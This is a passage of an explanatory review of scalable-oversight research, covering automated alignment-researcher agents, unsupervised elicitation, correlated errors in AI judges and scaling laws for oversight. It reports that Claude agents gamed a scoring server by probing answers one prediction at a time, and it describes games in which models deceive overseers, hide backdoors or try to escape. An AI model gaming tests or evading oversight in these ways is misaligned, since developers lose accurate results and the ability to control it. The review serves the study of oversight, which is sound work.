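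Experts would need to grade about 6,900 independent outputs from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 72.6% against 74.7%. Detecting a rise in approval of wrong outputs from 47% to 70%, like the one Wen, Zhong and colleagues found, would take about 70 wrong outputs from before training and 70 from after it. Testing whether judges stay reliable during training therefore takes far fewer outputs than testing which method reaches the highest peak.

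## Do results on checkable tasks hold where nobody can check?

Most experiments so far used mathematics, planted bugs or multiple-choice questions, because the researchers already had the answers. Developers want to use the methods on work that nobody can grade, such as deciding whether a safety experiment shows that a model is honest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, states that if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well a method carries over to it.

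Checkable tasks are still informative. A model receives the same text whether or not anyone knows the answer, so an experiment that hides the answers from the method can imitate the real situation fairly well. But researchers often use the answers to choose between methods, which a developer without answers can't do. Tasks with known answers may also be unusually easy, because people have often written about them, the questions have definite answers, and the datasets tend to contain equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

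### Nine AI agents with access to a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong student on a weak teacher's labels. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

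Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, and the agents shared their findings and code. They never saw the gold labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that used those labels to calculate PGR.

An agent that can score its predictions an unlimited number of times can find the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the new score. If a test has 1,000 pairs and the student could gain at most 20 percentage points on its teacher, correcting one prediction raises PGR by 0.005. Agents used this method on the five pairs they were least sure of. They also trained models with many random seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests.

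Picking the method with the best score also uses the gold labels, even when no one cheats. If 100 equally good methods have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of them will score about 0.075 too high. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but a developer without gold labels could not have run the search that found the winning method.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on new tasks, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where it scored about double what the human-tuned methods did. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

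### Why one method failed on a larger model

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and Anthropic's production training system. The held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it has a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, compared with 0.93 for another method. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how the agents' best methods would have done.

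The method treats the teacher's label as one piece of evidence and the student's own opinion as another:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and average the results.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each kind of pair, from signs such as its confidence and whether the student agrees.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the teacher's label to get a probability that each reply is better.
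4. Train the student on these probabilities, use the trained student to improve the estimates, and repeat.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

new odds that A is better = student's odds for A × (chance of the teacher's label if A is better) / (chance of that label if B is better)

If the teacher chooses B and is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one, the last fraction is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

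| Student's initial probability for A | After taking account of the teacher's label | Training label favours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | A |
| 60% | 50% | Neither |
| 52% | 42% | B |

The student overrides the teacher's label only when its own preference is stronger. On Anthropic's production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, so the method could add little.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They asked only for a one-letter answer and did not try letting the model reason first. Their explanation is plausible because Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels each example using other examples as context, had produced useful labels with a Claude 4 Sonnet model. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were using.

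A developer could have noticed this failure without gold labels, because weak preferences show up in the model's probabilities. If a model strongly preferred the wrong answer, its probabilities would not reveal the error.

Methods transferred better in a follow-up project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, working on one fault at a time and trying to improve three to five benchmarks together. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

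In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version. This is better evidence than the Sonnet 4 trial that automated research can help at production scale. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that people already know how to measure.

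### Easy benchmarks and small datasets

A high score can also reflect an easy test. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered and compared it with much simpler methods on the same datasets. The table shows how much these methods, using about 2,000 training examples, narrowed the gap between the untrained model and one given gold labels.

| Labels on the examples | Shown in the prompt | Used for repeated fine-tuning |
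|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | Not used directly |
| The model's guesses after seeing random labels | Not tested | 62–96% |
| The model's own guesses, made consistent and reused as examples | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of task it had and how to answer. On a dataset of helpful and harmless replies, a single example with a random label did almost as well as several with gold labels. Closing most of the gap on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a method could replace expert judgment.

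With about 30,000 examples, training on gold labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points, while most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a small training run mostly brings out what a model already knows, while a large one also teaches it something new. Unsupervised labels can help bring out existing knowledge, but it is not obvious how they could add to it. The researchers did not test ICM itself on the larger datasets.

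They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their attempt on the dataset of helpful replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples, and nobody would have known when to stop without gold labels.

The 91% accuracy that ICM's labels led to on common misconceptions also looks less impressive now, because the rule that kept the labels consistent used the gold labels. It required any two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. If a model recognised one answer as obviously false, the rule could determine the labels for all the other answers to that question. No such rule would be available for a question whose answer nobody knows.

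### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without the features that make ordinary benchmarks easy. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled questions in the hope of doing well on hard ones. Some methods prompt a Llama model for its answer. Others use a probe, a simple formula that scores how true a statement is from the model's internal activity.

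The first datasets contained a feature that the model might detect more easily than truth. In one, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

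Political leaning was a stronger distraction. In another dataset, each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and an unrelated label for its political leaning. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, all but one method still gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception combined many probes, but it did not help in a similar test with offensive comments.

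Labels that follow political leaning can be coherent, because they contain no contradictions and the model can predict each label from the others. A method that searches for coherence could therefore select them. If truth and political leaning are unrelated and each splits the statements evenly, these labels are right half the time. For a reward model, the distracting feature could be a confident style or a belief that most labellers share.

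Canavan and colleagues next varied the mix of examples. A developer looking for malicious code, for instance, will have mostly harmless code to train a detector on. The researchers used sequences of computer commands and made either 99% or all of the training examples safe. They measured how often a method scored a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that learned from these examples exceeded 75%. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

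Unbalanced training data did not always hurt. On mathematics problems, two kinds of probe did at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were right, which surprised the researchers. The same probes did much worse when every training solution was right. A developer who doesn't know the mix of right and wrong solutions can't tell which result to expect.

The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method was about as confident about the opinions as the mathematics, or more so. One method that reuses its own labels as examples marked all the liberal answers as correct, according to the team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

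Combining several probes, or adding labels from easy questions, sometimes helped, but no method was reliable on all the tests. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the model, nor the weak-to-strong methods that gave Burns and colleagues their best results, so those may be more robust. Some of the datasets are also artificial, especially the mixture of school mathematics and politics. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures may go unnoticed. If a developer uses an unsupervised method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the developer may not discover that the method has learned the wrong concept until it fails badly.

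### AI helpers that make the same mistakes

A developer who can't check the work could ask a second AI to do it. How much that helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure of this overlap:

overlap = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

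Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, the overlap is 0.5, which makes a large difference when one model checks the other. Suppose one model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the other checks the answers but misses any error it would have made itself. The checker misses 10 of the 100 errors if the two models' errors are independent, but 55 if the overlap is 0.5.

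Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' probabilities and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. AI judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family above a more accurate model from another family.

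In weak-to-strong training, students gained more from their teachers when the two initially made different mistakes. These results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that making a model less similar to its teacher would by itself improve training.

Differently built judges can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They had all the models judge the same essays, conversations and answers against written criteria, then compared the verdicts with human ratings.

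The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels and had three language models judge the same items. They compared the results with what they would expect if errors were independent.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

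More expensive language models also repeated most of the errors. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to one of the cheaper language models saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. A majority vote would correct few errors like these, just as it would correct few of the mistakes that labellers share.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. When several people had rated an item that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, in which case better instructions might fix the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch can't distinguish these explanations from a third, that the models share habits because of their training data.

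Confident errors are especially hard to find without gold labels, because neither model's confidence is low enough to flag them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes a similar danger, where a strong student model becomes confidently wrong on examples beyond its teacher's ability. Its experiments on two preference datasets suggest that variance in the student's outputs may give an early warning, but researchers would first have to test that signal, too, on tasks with known answers.

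### Oversight as the gap grows

Future AI systems may be much further ahead of their overseers than the models in these experiments were. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight would weaken. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it. They related skill at each game to general ability, measured by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. On that scale, a 400-point lead predicts that users will prefer the stronger model in about 91% of comparisons.

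| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. The figures already assume the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, the chain works only 51% of the time.

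The trends differ between games. More capable judges did better on most of the debate datasets, while more capable debaters were not noticeably better at misleading them. This is encouraging for debate, even though the estimate at 400 points is close to chance. In the coding game, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

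These percentages come from lines fitted to the game results, so they are rough projections, not failure rates for real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive but did not train them to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability because they depend on what voters like. The researchers could calculate success only because every game had a known outcome.

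### Choosing a method before the answers arrive

The most informative tests would withhold gold labels until the developer had chosen a method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two sources for such tests. One is work that experts can check but non-experts can't, as in a sandwiching experiment. The other is finished research whose outcome is known to the researchers but is too recent to be in the model's training data.

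Sandwiching would be closer to real use if the answers were expensive or slow to arrive. For example, a research group could collect 400 pairs of planned experiments with results due in six months, and ask which experiment in each pair will produce the larger effect. Non-experts would judge the pairs alone, with an AI critic or after a debate, and a model would label them without supervision. Each team would have to fix its method, settings and stopping point before any results came in, and would receive one score at the end. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

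Experimental results depend partly on luck, so even an excellent judge would get some pairs wrong. The group should therefore also ask specialists to judge the pairs in advance. Some pairs should involve a popular but mistaken belief that could mislead both people and models, and the mix of right and wrong answers should be uneven, because the unsupervised methods failed under those conditions.

Such a study could also measure how far to trust ordinary benchmarks. The group would rank a set of methods by their results on checkable tasks, then rank them again once the delayed answers arrived. If the two rankings were similar, developers would have some reason to choose methods by their benchmark results. With ten methods, the study could detect only a strong relationship, because the rank correlation would have to be about 0.65 or more to be distinguishable from chance. With 20 methods, about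 0.45 would be enough.

For some questions, waiting for the answer doesn't help. A developer may need to know whether a powerful AI would behave well if it had the chance to do serious harm, and giving it that chance is not an acceptable way to find out. Developers would then need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a form of oversight that has already worked on questions whose answers came later.
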